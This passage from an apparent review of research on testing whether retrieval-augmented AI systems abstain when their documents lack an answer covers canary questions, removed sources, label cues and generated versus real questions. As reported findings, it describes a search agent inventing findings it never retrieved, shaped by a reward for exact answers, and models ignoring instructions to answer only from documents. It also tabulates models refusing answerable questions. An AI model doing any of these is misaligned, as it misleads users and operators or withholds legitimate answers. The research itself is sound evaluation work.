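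0.848 − 5 × 33 ÷ 3,000 = 0.793

Canaries make up only 1.8% of the questions, and with the four-point penalty, counting right answers to them as right would not change the ranking. With a nine-point penalty, the canary rule puts CustomGPT.ai ahead of Gemini, by 0.645 to 0.588. Without the rule, Gemini would lead by about 0.698 to 0.665.

The canary column is more informative than the score. The three products were right about equally often when they answered, but Gemini answered nearly every canary and the other two declined most of them.

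Caution has a drawback on the other 982 questions, where the paper's figures imply that OpenAI's product abstained about 2% of the time and CustomGPT.ai's about 10%. The two products declined almost the same number of canaries, so CustomGPT.ai gained little from its extra refusals. Of its 289 abstentions on the 982 questions, 258 came without citations, and Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that it declines when its search finds nothing. But a refusal has nothing to cite, so the missing citations could be a result of abstaining rather than a sign that the search failed.

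The sample is small, at 18 questions. Asking each one three times does not give 54 independent trials, because a product that answers a canary once will usually answer it again. The paper's confidence interval for CustomGPT.ai, 9% to 29%, treats the 54 trials as independent. The same formula with 3 answered canaries out of 18 gives 6% to 39%. Gemini's interval would still start above 70%, so its difference from the other two is probably not due to chance. CustomGPT.ai answered three canaries and OpenAI answered four, and the researchers say that no test could distinguish the two products.

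The products also received different prompts. OpenAI's and Gemini's were told to rely on the knowledge base and given wording to use when declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such a message with each request, and its standing instructions lacked the part about declining. The researchers discovered this afterwards and argue that it put their own product at a disadvantage, which is reasonable if only the added instructions are considered. But the platform may contain other guidance that makes its model cautious, so the result is weak evidence about the underlying models. Gemini answered 53 of 54 times even though it had been told how to decline.

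### Removing the source on purpose

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan and colleagues made such gaps deliberately. Besides the 257 Natural Questions mentioned earlier, they used 300 HotpotQA questions that link facts from different articles. They ran each question once with the full Wikipedia index and once without the supporting articles, which removed about 30 passages per question. They also filtered out any other passage that contained the answer's wording. Because the question is the same in both runs, its phrasing cannot explain a difference between them.

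After the supporting articles were removed, 491 of the 748 Natural Questions candidates that had passed all the earlier checks still had the answer's wording somewhere in the 50 best remaining passages, as did 851 of the 1,634 HotpotQA candidates. The researchers discarded these questions, probably some of them needlessly, since a passage can mention a name without answering the question. Even so, deleting one document may not be enough to make a question unanswerable.

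The library's question about carrying over leave would not have qualified for this study. The researchers excluded questions with purely numerical, year, or yes/no answers because these could still be answered without the missing document or would be scored unreliably.

They tested seven search agents, which are language models that choose their own search terms and can search repeatedly. Each agent could search up to eight times. Repeated retrieval lowered abstention in DeclineCraft, so agents may be especially likely to answer rather than abstain. With an ordinary search tool, most agents rarely abstained, and 65% of their wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

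### A search tool that reports a miss

The main experiment changed the tool, not the models. For unanswerable questions, the tool returned a message instead of passages, saying it had found no reliable results and the index might lack the information. A second version of the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". For comparison, the researchers kept the ordinary tool but added an instruction to the system prompt to answer "unknown" if the results contained no supporting evidence.

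The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which six of the agents abstained, first for Natural Questions and then for HotpotQA.

| Agent | Ordinary tool | Instruction in prompt | Tool reports a miss | Tool also suggests "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 / 12.3 | 19.5 / 17.7 | 90.7 / 97.3 | 94.9 / 98.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 / 41.3 | 33.5 / 51.0 | 99.6 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
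| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 / 40.7 | 24.9 / 47.3 | 34.2 / 80.3 | 69.6 / 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 / 2.3 | 11.3 / 16.7 | 1.6 / 4.0 | 6.2 / 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 / 2.0 | 21.4 / 20.0 | 2.7 / 4.7 | 5.4 / 7.3 |
| Search-R1 | 0 / 0 | not tested | 0.8 / 0.7 | 5.1 / 4.0 |

The message worked far better than the instruction for the two Qwen models and Haiku, cutting their wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5% on average. Keeping the passages but warning that they might be irrelevant raised abstention only from 24.4% to 29.2%. These models seem to answer from whatever passages they are given, so removing the passages helps more than warning about them.

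Search-R1 is a small model trained to search, with a reward for answers that exactly matched the reference. Answering "unknown" never earned a reward, so its failure to abstain is what one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. In 72% of the cases where it answered wrongly after the tool reported a miss, its reasoning described a finding it had never been given. Once, after four such messages and no passages, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius," which is true in *Hamlet* but did not come from its searches.

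The message could not have reduced accuracy on answerable questions, because the researchers knew which questions were unanswerable and triggered the message only for those. A real tool would have to detect its own misses. The most sensitive detector they tried with Qwen3-8B used a language model to judge the passages. It caught 61% of the unanswerable Natural Questions but wrongly reported a miss for 28% of the answerable ones.

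Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the message and answered from memory. Averaged over both models and both question sets, they gave the right answer to 39% of the unanswerable questions after the tool had reported a miss. Their searches also show the influence of memory. The filter that removes passages containing the answer's wording had to act more often for the Claude models than for the others, because Claude often searched for the answer it already suspected. (Sonnet's abstention rate does not mean that it answered everything else: it gave no final answer to about a quarter of the questions, and the study counts these separately.)

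*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found the same habit in other search agents, which based more than half of their queries on their own guesses rather than on anything they had retrieved. In that study, though, six models correctly answered an average of 26.1% of a set of hard research questions in at least one of four attempts without search, but only 6.2% when they searched a collection with the supporting documents removed. Some of the remaining documents had been chosen to mislead, which probably drew the models away from what they remembered. Testing a model without documents therefore shows what it can recall, but not how often it will rely on that memory when it is given irrelevant passages.

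### Whether a true answer can be a failure

Factual hallucinations, as do Rosario and colleagues define them, are wrong answers, while grounding violations are answers that the knowledge base doesn't support, whether or not they are true. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" only for falsehoods. A correct answer to a canary is therefore a failure by do Rosario and colleagues' standard but a success by Kalai and colleagues' standard.

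*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the case for the strict view with the example of a system that names Shakespeare as the author of *Romeo and Juliet* when its only document mentions *Hamlet*. The user cannot check the answer against the document, and a system that answers from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong.

Opus 5.5's results show that the second reason applies in practice. After the tool reported a miss, the model gave right answers to 46.3% of the Natural Questions and wrong or hedged answers to another 46.3%. Under the four-point penalty, it would average −1.39 points per question, even with every true answer counted as right. The study scored answers by matching words, which marks some right answers as wrong, but about 80% of the answers would have to be right to break even.

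However, a system that declines to say who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* doesn't help a student. This supports the view of Joren and colleagues that models may use memory to fill gaps in the documents. They also found that models sometimes used insufficient passages to correctly answer questions they had failed without any documents. An "unsupported" answer can therefore come partly from the passages and partly from memory or a guess. A rule that forbids every unsupported answer would also exclude these correct answers.

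*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Emmy Liu et al., 2025; not the group behind CRUMQs) traces such disagreements to an unstated choice about what counts as the truth. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is true of the real world, so a tester has to decide in advance whether to judge replies against the passage or the world.

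However, their definition covers only false claims, and documents that don't address a point can't make an answer about it false. The library's handbook doesn't establish whether five days or ten can be carried over; only the council's policy shows which is correct. An operator who wants both answers treated as failures therefore needs a separate requirement that the documents support every answer.

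Whether to impose that requirement depends on what the system is for. The library's employees will act on the answer and may have to show where a rule comes from, so they need a source even when "five" is correct. A general study assistant is meant to give true answers, so the same requirement would mostly cause needless refusals. As a compromise, a system can tell users that its documents lack the answer and give one from its training, labeled as unverified, provided the operator is confident that users will notice the label.

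The model also has to be told the purpose. In their basic prompt, Chandradevan and his co-authors told the agents to answer using the search tool and to reply "unknown" if they could not answer. This did not forbid answering from memory, so it is hard to say that Opus disobeyed when it did so correctly. The added instruction did forbid unsupported answers, but Opus still answered 29.0% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions correctly from memory and got another 44.0% wrong, which counts as a failure on either view.

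Researchers can leave the choice to the reader by counting true and false unsupported answers separately. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of RAG responses with labelled errors, similarly counts unsupported but possibly true statements as hallucinations and tags them so that others can exclude them. The canary results allow the same split. Gemini gave false answers in 37% of its 54 replies to canaries and true ones in 61%. The figures were 11% and 11% for OpenAI, and 6% and 11% for CustomGPT.ai. An operator who needs traceable answers can add the two figures, while one who cares only about truth can use the first.

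## Whether the wording gives the label away

Chandradevan and his co-authors asked each question twice, with and without its source, so the wording could not reveal whether it was answerable. Generated tests rarely do this. Their answerable and unanswerable questions often come from different prompts or documents, and may differ in ways unrelated to whether the documents contain an answer. Researchers call such a difference a cue. If most of the unanswerable questions about the library handbook began with "What exactly", a program could label them correctly without reading the handbook.

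Cues are most harmful when someone trains a detector on labelled examples. The detector may learn the cue instead of the task and fail on questions without it. That could be why the classifiers that Lavi and colleagues trained on one question set did so much worse on others. An ordinary RAG system has never received the test's labels, so it can't learn from them that "What exactly" signals an unanswerable question. But its task can still be too easy, for instance if the passages are plainly about something else.

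### Three ways to make evidence insufficient

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen and colleagues measured cues in six question sets. They distinguished three ways to turn a complete case into an insufficient one and illustrated them with a question about the film *Parasite*. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, a second gives his year of birth, and a third mentions an award the film won in 2019.

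| Construction | Question | Passages | Missing fact | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete case) | When was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director, birth year | None | |
| Deletion | Same | Director | Birth year | One passage instead of two |
| Substitution | Same | Director, award | Birth year | Something about the award passage |
| Question swap | Where was *Parasite*'s director born? | Director, birth year | Birthplace | Wording of the question |

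ELOQ writes a new question about an unchanged article, which is a kind of question swap. Removing articles from a search index is more like substitution, because the search returns the next-best passages in their place.

To measure a cue, the researchers pair each sufficient case with the insufficient cases from the same source. A scorer gives every case a number, and a higher number should mean better evidence. Then:

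pairwise accuracy = (pairs with the sufficient case ranked higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The scorer can be as simple as a count of the passages. In the deletion example, the complete case has two passages and the insufficient case has one, so counting ranks them correctly. If counting does well across a whole test, a high score on that test is poor evidence that a detector can judge whether passages answer a question.

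### What the cues gave away

The clearest result comes from SQuAD 2.0, where counting how many of a question's words appear in the paragraph separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a pairwise accuracy of 0.993. The accuracy fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were near-misses that crowdworkers had written about the same paragraph. A test that takes its unanswerable questions from another subject therefore mostly checks whether the question and the paragraph share words.

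Chen and colleagues then tried four cues on all six sets. The first is the number of passages. The second and third are simple classifiers, one trained only on the words of the questions and the other only on the words of the passages. The fourth is the lowest word coverage. The program calculates the share of the question's words that each passage contains, giving rare words more weight, and takes the lowest of these shares. Arrows in the table show how the score changed after the researchers added the same 20 passages to both sides of each pair.

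| Question set | Construction | Passage count | Question only | Passages only | Lowest word coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question swap | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.500 → 0.484 | 0.577 → 0.535 |
| Fresh Wikipedia | Question swap | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.500 → 0.490 | 0.939 → 0.544 |
| HotpotQA | Substitution | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.763 → 0.743 | 0.941 → 0.510 |
| MuSiQue | Substitution | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.759 → 0.768 | 0.524 → 0.502 |
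| NeoQA (invented news) | Deletion | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.568 → 0.515 | 0.489 → 0.500 |
| IIRC (incomplete articles) | The set's own labels | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.839 → 0.665 | 0.248 → 0.500 |

In IIRC, answerable questions usually come with more passages, so counting the passages alone scores 0.891. The 0.248 in the same row also reflects a cue, because reversing the ranking would give 0.752.

The HotpotQA figure is 0.941 because the researchers replaced a needed passage with one from a different question's set. The typical replacement covered 4.6% of the question's weighted words, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced. MuSiQue's creators found their distractors by searching for the individual steps of each question, which probably helps explain why word coverage scores only 0.524 there. MuSiQue's sets also contain 20 passages, so the replacement is less likely to be the one with the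 lowest coverage.

A question-only classifier can't distinguish the two sides of a pair when both have the same question, which is why the scores were 0.500. It did better on SQuAD 2.0, even though people had written those questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of the unanswerable ones by type, 29 depended on an added or removed negation or on an antonym. One asks, "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" A classifier could easily learn to associate the word "never" with unanswerable questions.

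Adding passages removed the word-coverage cue on HotpotQA. With 20 additions, one of the new passages usually had the lowest coverage in both sets of a pair, and 97.9% of pairs tied. But the passages-only classifier still scored 0.743, so the supporting passages must differ from the distractors in vocabulary. Adding passages also doesn't change the question's wording or which set has more passages.

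Even where the coverage score fell, answerable and unanswerable questions may still differ in how many words they share with the passage. In the fresh Wikipedia set, both questions in a pair are about the same passage. Scoring by the *highest* coverage would presumably still show that the passage shares more words with the answerable question, however many irrelevant passages surrounded it.

The researchers also looked at pairs whose two sides matched on one cue. When both sides of an IIRC pair had the same number of passages, their proposed detector's score fell from 0.926 to 0.773. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that they simply asked whether the evidence was sufficient, lost 4 to 11 points on the four sets they checked. Luna had no training on these labels, so the matched pairs may just be harder. Matching on one cue can also leave another in place. In 831 of 832 NeoQA pairs with equal numbers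 of supporting passages, the sufficient side had fewer passages overall. A small model answering yes or no scored 0.112 on these pairs, which suggests that it rated larger sets as better evidence.

### Near-misses written by a model

Chen and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to write the fresh Wikipedia questions from passages in articles created after July 2026. For each passage, the model wrote one answerable question and up to two unanswerable ones, for example by replacing a name or adding a premise about something the passage does not mention. A program checked that the passage contained the answer to the answerable question and lacked the new name or premise in the unanswerable ones. In each of three rounds, the researchers then dropped the 8% of question groups whose labels were easiest to predict from the question text, which left 1,006 of 1,294 groups.

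After filtering, the question-only classifier still scored 0.656. Word coverage scored 0.939, far above its 0.577 on the crowdworkers' questions. The filter could not have detected this cue because it never compared a question with its passage. Luna scored 0.864, lower than word coverage, but its outputs were only yes or no, so many pairs tied.

Whether an absent name should count as a cue is debatable. A passage that never mentions a person usually can't answer a question about that person, so it is sensible for a system to use the absence as a reason not to answer. But a good score on such questions is weak evidence of how the system would handle questions that use only the documents' own vocabulary. The same problem affects ELOQ, whose final filter also favours absent names. SQuAD's crowdworkers, by contrast, had to refer to things that the paragraph mentioned.

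### Edited passages

A tester can change a name inside a passage instead of replacing the whole passage. In the *Parasite* example, putting another director's name in the passage about Bong's birth would break the link between the film and the year while leaving nearly every word in place. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with deletion on MuSiQue. A classifier based on surface features, such as length and shared words, scored 0.959 when all the supporting passages were missing, 0.922 when one was missing, and 0.568 when only a name had changed.

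Editing a passage also leaves a trace that can give the label away. On HotpotQA pairs made in this way, a language model calculated how probable the text of each passage was, without comparing passages or judging whether they answered the question. This scored 0.997, presumably because the new name is unlikely in its context.

They therefore added a control in which the new name appears in both passages. The text is now false, but it still links the film to a director and the director to a birth year. A detector that responds only to a missing link should treat this version like the original. The table shows pairwise accuracies on 2,276 HotpotQA questions for a classifier trained on the hidden states of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and for Gemma 4 31B, which was not trained for the task.

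| Comparison | Trained classifier | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranked above broken | 0.995 | 0.859 |
| Original ranked above edited but intact | 0.932 | 0.546 |
| Edited but intact ranked above broken | 0.692 | 0.822 |

The ideal scores are about 0.5 in the second row and 1 in the third. The classifier's near-perfect score in the first row therefore depends heavily on detecting edits, and Gemma seems to assess the evidence better despite its lower score in the first row. The third row slightly disadvantages the classifier because the intact version has two edited passages and the broken one has only one. When both had two, the classifier's score rose to about 0.91, so it evidently responds to broken links as well as to edits.

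Methods that involve no training can also be sensitive to edits. When asked directly, the Qwen model itself ranked the original above the edited but intact version with an accuracy of 0.803.

### Twelve models told to abstain

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient cases, drawn evenly from the six sets, and told each model to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The figures given earlier for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B come from this test.

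| Model | Insufficient: answered anyway (%) | Sufficient: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 99.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3 | 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.0 | 7.7 |
| Falcon3 7B | 68.0 | 16.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 82.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.3 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 40.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.7 | 11.7 |

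On average, the models answered 63.6% of the insufficient cases and refused 13.9% of the sufficient ones. Larger size helped, but not consistently. Qwen3 0.6B answered fewer insufficient cases than Qwen3 8B but refused far more of the sufficient ones.

Cues in the wording cannot explain these failures, since such cues would make the insufficient cases easier to recognize. In several of the sets, a crude program could use cues to rank more than 89% of pairs correctly, yet most of the models still answered more than half of the insufficient cases. Cues are much easier to use with labelled examples, or when both sides of a pair can be compared, than when a question is presented on its own.

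As in other tests, the models may have answered some questions correctly from memory. Some refusals may also have been justified, because the researchers cut passages off at 1,600 characters, which could have removed an answer. The models are small or mid-sized, and several date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Five passages that do not help

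Brehme and Jatowt's TRIAD, described in August 2026, starts from a chunk of the knowledge base, finds similar chunks, and has a model write a question that links them. A second model checks the question and answer, and rejects any question that a single chunk can answer. It returns a rejected question with its reasons, and the first model can revise it once. Of the 600 questions for each collection, 481 passed these checks for HotpotQA's documents and 478 for MuSiQue's.

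Brehme and Jatowt make a question unanswerable by leaving its wording unchanged and giving the tested model five documents that don't help to answer it. They take these documents from searches for text similar to the needed chunks, after a model has labelled each result as relevant or not. In this test, GPT-5 nano recognized 94% of the contexts as insufficient, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognized more than 99%.

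Flash-Lite had an advantage because it had also labelled the documents as irrelevant, but Gemma did almost as well without that advantage.

In TRIAD, a question's wording can't give its label away, because the same questions serve as both the answerable and the unanswerable ones. TRIAD also shows what a model does when a search fails completely.

A context with none of the needed facts is about the easiest kind to recognize as insufficient, so the reported test does not show whether a model would notice that one fact out of three is missing. TRIAD's design allows a partly relevant document among the five, but the reported test included no such document. Brehme and Jatowt also give no over-refusal rate.

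Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found similarly high abstention in three much smaller models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. When all five passages lacked the answer, they answered at most 1% of questions, even though these were the passages that best matched the question. The response format probably helped, because it required an explicit choice between "answer" and "abstain" in a separate field. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained as a search agent without such a field in Chandradevan and colleagues' study.

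Setiawan then edited one passage to support a wrong answer, such as by crediting a song to Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The models answered 41.6% of these questions on average. Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure to abstain, but by Joren and colleagues' definition the edited context is sufficient, even though it is false. A model that replies "Anne Archer" is using its documents as a RAG system should, so the experiment is better evidence about how far models trust a false document than about whether they notice a missing fact.

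### Controls for a test builder

The easiest control is to run programs that can't judge evidence and see how well they do. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tried this in *SURE-RAG* on a pilot test built from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence. Programs that used only the evidence text, only its length, or only shared words all scored 21% to 41% higher than the detector under development. The researchers kept the pilot only as a warning and built their main test from HotpotQA, where the best such program reached 68% of the detector's score.

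On a small test, this check can reveal less because scores vary by chance. With 100 unanswerable and 200 answerable questions, a classifier that has learned nothing will usually score between about 0.43 and 0.57, so a score of 0.70 is a reason to rewrite the questions but 0.55 is not. The check can also help with choosing a generator, as Thakur and colleagues did for DeclineCraft.

Careful construction prevents many cues. If changing the evidence is what makes a question unanswerable, the question and the number of passages should stay the same, and the replacement passage should come from a search for that question, not from another question's documents. If the question changes instead, one model should write both the answerable and unanswerable questions, with instructions to mention only people and things that appear in the documents. Rajpurkar and colleagues showed their crowdworkers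 answerable questions as examples so that the unanswerable ones would look similar. A generator's prompt can include such examples too.

A test with edited passages also needs answerable versions with the same number of edits as the unanswerable ones. The edits need checking too. When Han and colleagues changed a name in both passages, 125 of 463 attempts also changed how well the earlier passage matched the question, and only an automatic check caught them.

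A detector should also be tested on insufficient cases made by a method it was not trained on. On their constructed test, Qiu and colleagues' detector scored 0.895 and GPT-4o scored 0.728, where 1 is perfect. On HaluBench, a collection of answers labelled for hallucination, the detector scored 0.334 and GPT-4o scored 0.739. HaluBench also has longer answers and different labels, so wording cues are only one possible reason for the reversal.

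Finally, a tester can let real searches produce the insufficient cases. Chen and colleagues ran a keyword search and a vector search for each question, took five passages from each, and kept 3,149 pairs in which only one search had found all the listed supporting passages. They didn't delete or edit any text. The labels depend on that list being complete, but Kochergin and Konovalov found that unlisted passages often contained the answer. The pairs also contained a cue to the label. On HotpotQA, the vector search had found the complete set in 79.6% of pairs, so a detector could score 0.796 just by recognizing which search the passages came from.

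## A hospital and a university: generated questions compared with real ones

A generated question can be correctly labelled and free of cues in its wording, and still be one no user would ask. To check this, a tester needs people who know the users, or questions from the users themselves. Researchers building a chatbot for a Dutch hospital asked the hospital's specialists, and researchers building one for a university faculty in Warsaw asked its students.

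### Leaflets in two halves

González Torres, Bîndilă and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Question-Answer Generation for Evaluating RAG-based Chatbots*, worked with 1,320 Dutch leaflets about medical procedures and hospital services. Their program split the leaflets into 13,216 sections and grouped these by topic. GPT-3.5 then wrote about 5,000 question-answer pairs from a sample of the sections, sometimes in the role of an elderly patient or the parent of a sick child. Filters removed near-duplicates and pairs whose answers had little in common with their section, which left about 500.

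To get unanswerable questions, the researchers divided the topics into two groups, as far apart in subject as possible, and dropped sections from leaflets that had material in both. They then loaded one group into the chatbot and asked it questions about the other. GPT-3.5 didn't write any of these questions to be unanswerable.

This method needs no news articles or other outside sources, so it would work for a private collection like the library's handbook. But it produces questions that are easy to recognize as unanswerable. One of them asks how actigraphy can diagnose sleep problems in children. If the chatbot's collection contains only leaflets on unrelated subjects, the passages it retrieves will contain hardly any of the question's words. Chen and colleagues found with SQuAD 2.0 that counting shared words can identify nearly all such mismatches.

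### What the specialists accepted

Five hospital specialists reviewed 490 of the pairs and marked 278 (57%) as correct. They found only 12 wrong answers. In many of the other pairs, they considered the question irrelevant or too specific, so GPT-3.5 seems to have been better at answering from a leaflet than at guessing what a patient would want to know.

The 57% is a rough figure. Two specialists reviewed 85 of the pairs and chose exactly the same labels for 65% of them and entirely different ones for 20%. Specialists may also misjudge what patients ask, and the study had no questions from patients for comparison.

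### Two models from 2023

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 209 of the approved questions. It declined to answer about 90% when the chatbot had only the wrong half of the leaflets. It declined about 40% when the chatbot had the right half, possibly because the search often failed. Some of the answers it gave from the wrong half may have been correct, since general advice for patients could appear in both.

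They also tested a Dutch version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, giving it pages from the wrong half for 78 questions from each group. It never replied that it lacked the information. The model was weak even then. Vanroy (2023), in *Llama-2-13b-chat-dutch*, adapted it from a Llama 2 model that produced little Dutch, using mostly translated examples of instructions and chats. In March 2024, two months before the hospital study came out, Vanroy advised against using it because it had been made with too little data and computing power.

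The result shows how badly a small chatbot model could do at the time, but it is little evidence of how current ones perform. In the similar test by Brehme and Jatowt in 2026, the models recognized nearly all such contexts as insufficient.

### What students ask

The Warsaw chatbot answers questions about timetables, scholarships, courses and administrative procedures. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) used Google's NotebookLM at its default settings to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and received 322 different questions from 89 people.

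The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. For example, the researchers contrast a full-sentence question about the administrative requirements for next semester's registration with a student's "Session end date?"

The subjects differed too. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the generated ones. Another 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, which the generated set did not cover. Questions about thesis procedures were five times as common in the generated set.

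The generated questions drew on 165 sources (web pages or PDFs), and the students' questions drew on 53. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because only 165 of the students' questions could be matched to a source (it is a coincidence that this equals the number of sources). Even if those questions had been spread at random across the 165 sources, they would have covered only about 104. Still, the students' questions were clearly concentrated on fewer sources. The academic calendar was the source for 25% of the matched questions, while the most common source in the generated set accounted for 5.5%.

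Kucia and Gawlik point out that students may put less effort into a survey than into a conversation, which could make their questions shorter. But real queries were also shorter than generated ones when they came from the logs of a working system. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) took 1,000 queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia. These averaged 7 words, while the generated queries averaged 10 to 20. Only about a fifth of queries in the logs were well-formed.

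### The half without a single source

The researchers could not match the other 157 student questions (49%) to a single static source. They say these questions needed live data, needed personal context, or were too ambiguous. The table illustrates these three problems with invented questions to the library's system.

| Reason | Question | Helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Live data | Is the payroll office open right now? | Check a live source, or abstain |
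| Personal context | Do I get 25 days of leave? | Ask whether the employee works full-time |
| Ambiguity | Leave? | Ask what the employee wants to know |

Only the first question is unanswerable in the sense used here, because no handbook can show whether an office is open right now. The handbook contains the answer to the second once the employee mentions a full-time contract. The third resembles the underspecified requests in UAEval4RAG, and the handbook has a whole chapter that might contain the answer.

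Kucia and Gawlik do not say how many questions fell under each reason, so the share of questions on which a system should abstain could be much lower than 49%.

The study did not measure abstention either. NotebookLM wrote all its questions from existing documents, so the generated set contained no unanswerable ones. The published results also cover only the search, not the chatbot's replies. The study does show how far generated questions can differ from the questions students say they have.

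### A slower search that brought no gain

The researchers compared three versions of the search on the questions with a known source. Two used only vectors, with different database software (ChromaDB and Qdrant), and the third added keyword matching. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the right source was among the first five results. For comparison, the last row gives the score for always returning the five most requested sources.

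| Search | Generated questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, ChromaDB | 82.0 | 52.7 | 0.33 |
| Vectors, Qdrant | 84.9 | 54.5 | 1.57 |
| Vectors and keywords, Qdrant | 89.6 | 52.7 | 2.70 |
| Same five sources every time | 23.3 | 54.5 | |

A developer who had only the generated questions would choose the third version, which takes eight times as long as the first but found no more sources on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking "inverts", but the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is three questions out of 165, so it is safer to say that the three versions did equally well. Most of the extra time came from the change of database, since adding keywords made the search only 1.7 times slower.

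The chatbot's results in the last row are more worrying, because none of the three versions beat a fixed list of sources. The list had an unfair advantage, since the researchers could choose its sources only after seeing the students' questions. But its score shows that a few popular pages can account for much of a search score.

These figures help estimate how often a model will receive a context without the answer and should abstain. The best version found the right source for 90 of the 165 matched questions, or 28% of all 322. For the other 72%, the search missed the source or there was no single source to find. Some of those questions may still have been answerable from what the search returned. Even so, the model would have to recognize an insufficient context far more often than it would with the generated questions.

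The finding about keywords does not hold for other collections. With keyword matching added, the search returned documents for 72.2% of the Danish encyclopedia's real queries, up from 62.6%. Many of those queries name a topic, such as "human anatomy", that is probably also the title or main subject of an article.

Hussain and Nielbo found a different way that generated questions can give misleading results. Their system can have a language model expand the query or draft a hypothetical answer to search with, which is slow and expensive. They report that this step seemed necessary for more than 90% of generated queries but was needed for only 27.8% of real ones. The two figures do not seem comparable, though, because the 27.8% is the share of real queries for which searching without this step returned nothing. Their other results imply that the same measure would be roughly 40% for one of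 the generated sets, which is a much smaller gap.

### Words that a user would not know yet

Shortening the generated questions does not make them realistic. For the set with the 40% figure, a model had condensed longer questions into keyword phrases. One translates as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", which includes more detail than most people would type.

One cause is that a model knows things the user is still trying to find out. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models descriptions of 100 situations in which someone needs information, and compared the models' queries with those people had written for the same situations. In one, a friend who visited Britain during the mad cow outbreak is worried about their health. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance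 prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", using medical terms that weren't in the description or any of the human queries.

An automatic check classified 7.4% of the meaningful terms in the models' queries as knowledge of this kind. People who reviewed a sample agreed with about two thirds of the classifications, so the true rate may be closer to 5%. The 7.4% average also includes two prompts that deliberately showed the models text or terms from relevant documents. But the problem occurred in 97 of the 100 situations and under all five prompts, including one that told the models to avoid such terms. Generating extra queries and discarding the offending ones removed 99% of the cases.

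Most tests of abstention give the generator a chunk of the documents, so it has even more opportunity to reuse their vocabulary. An employee at the library might type "holidays left over?", while a generator given the handbook produces a question about how many unused days of annual leave carry over into the next year.

The effect on abstention is hard to predict. A precise question gives the model more details to check against the passages, which could make a missing fact easier to notice. But extra words can distract the model, as when the added scenarios in DeclineCraft lowered the abstention rate.

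### Which rankings carry over

Unrealistic questions would do less harm if they still ranked systems correctly. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this on four collections. For two of them, the human questions came from real users of chatbots at the software company Pegasystems, where two of the researchers worked. An expert had removed irrelevant and nonsensical questions from at least one of these two sets. GPT-4o generated 100 questions for each collection.

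The researchers ranked systems with each set of questions and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings score 1 and fully reversed rankings score −1. Four systems form six pairs, so two rankings that disagree on one pair score (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

The first experiment compared four search settings, which passed different numbers of chunks to the same model. The settings ranked mostly the same on generated questions as on real ones, with an average tau of 0.84 or 0.67 for three measures of how closely the answers matched the reference answers. This was a fairly easy test, since more chunks generally led to better scores on both kinds of question.

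The exception was a measure of whether the search ranked useful chunks highly, for which tau was only 0.08. The top chunk was usually enough for the generated questions, but the human questions often needed more than one. A developer relying on the generated set could therefore wrongly conclude that a single chunk is enough.

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the search the same and compared five language models, or four for one collection. The rankings from generated and real questions often disagreed, and some values of tau were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, and that questions and reference answers written by GPT-4o may favour models with a similar style. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) found signs that web search queries from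 GPT-4 favoured systems built on GPT models. Most systems also scored higher on generated queries than on real ones, though the overall rankings agreed moderately to strongly. The study used only 31 generated queries and 51 real ones.

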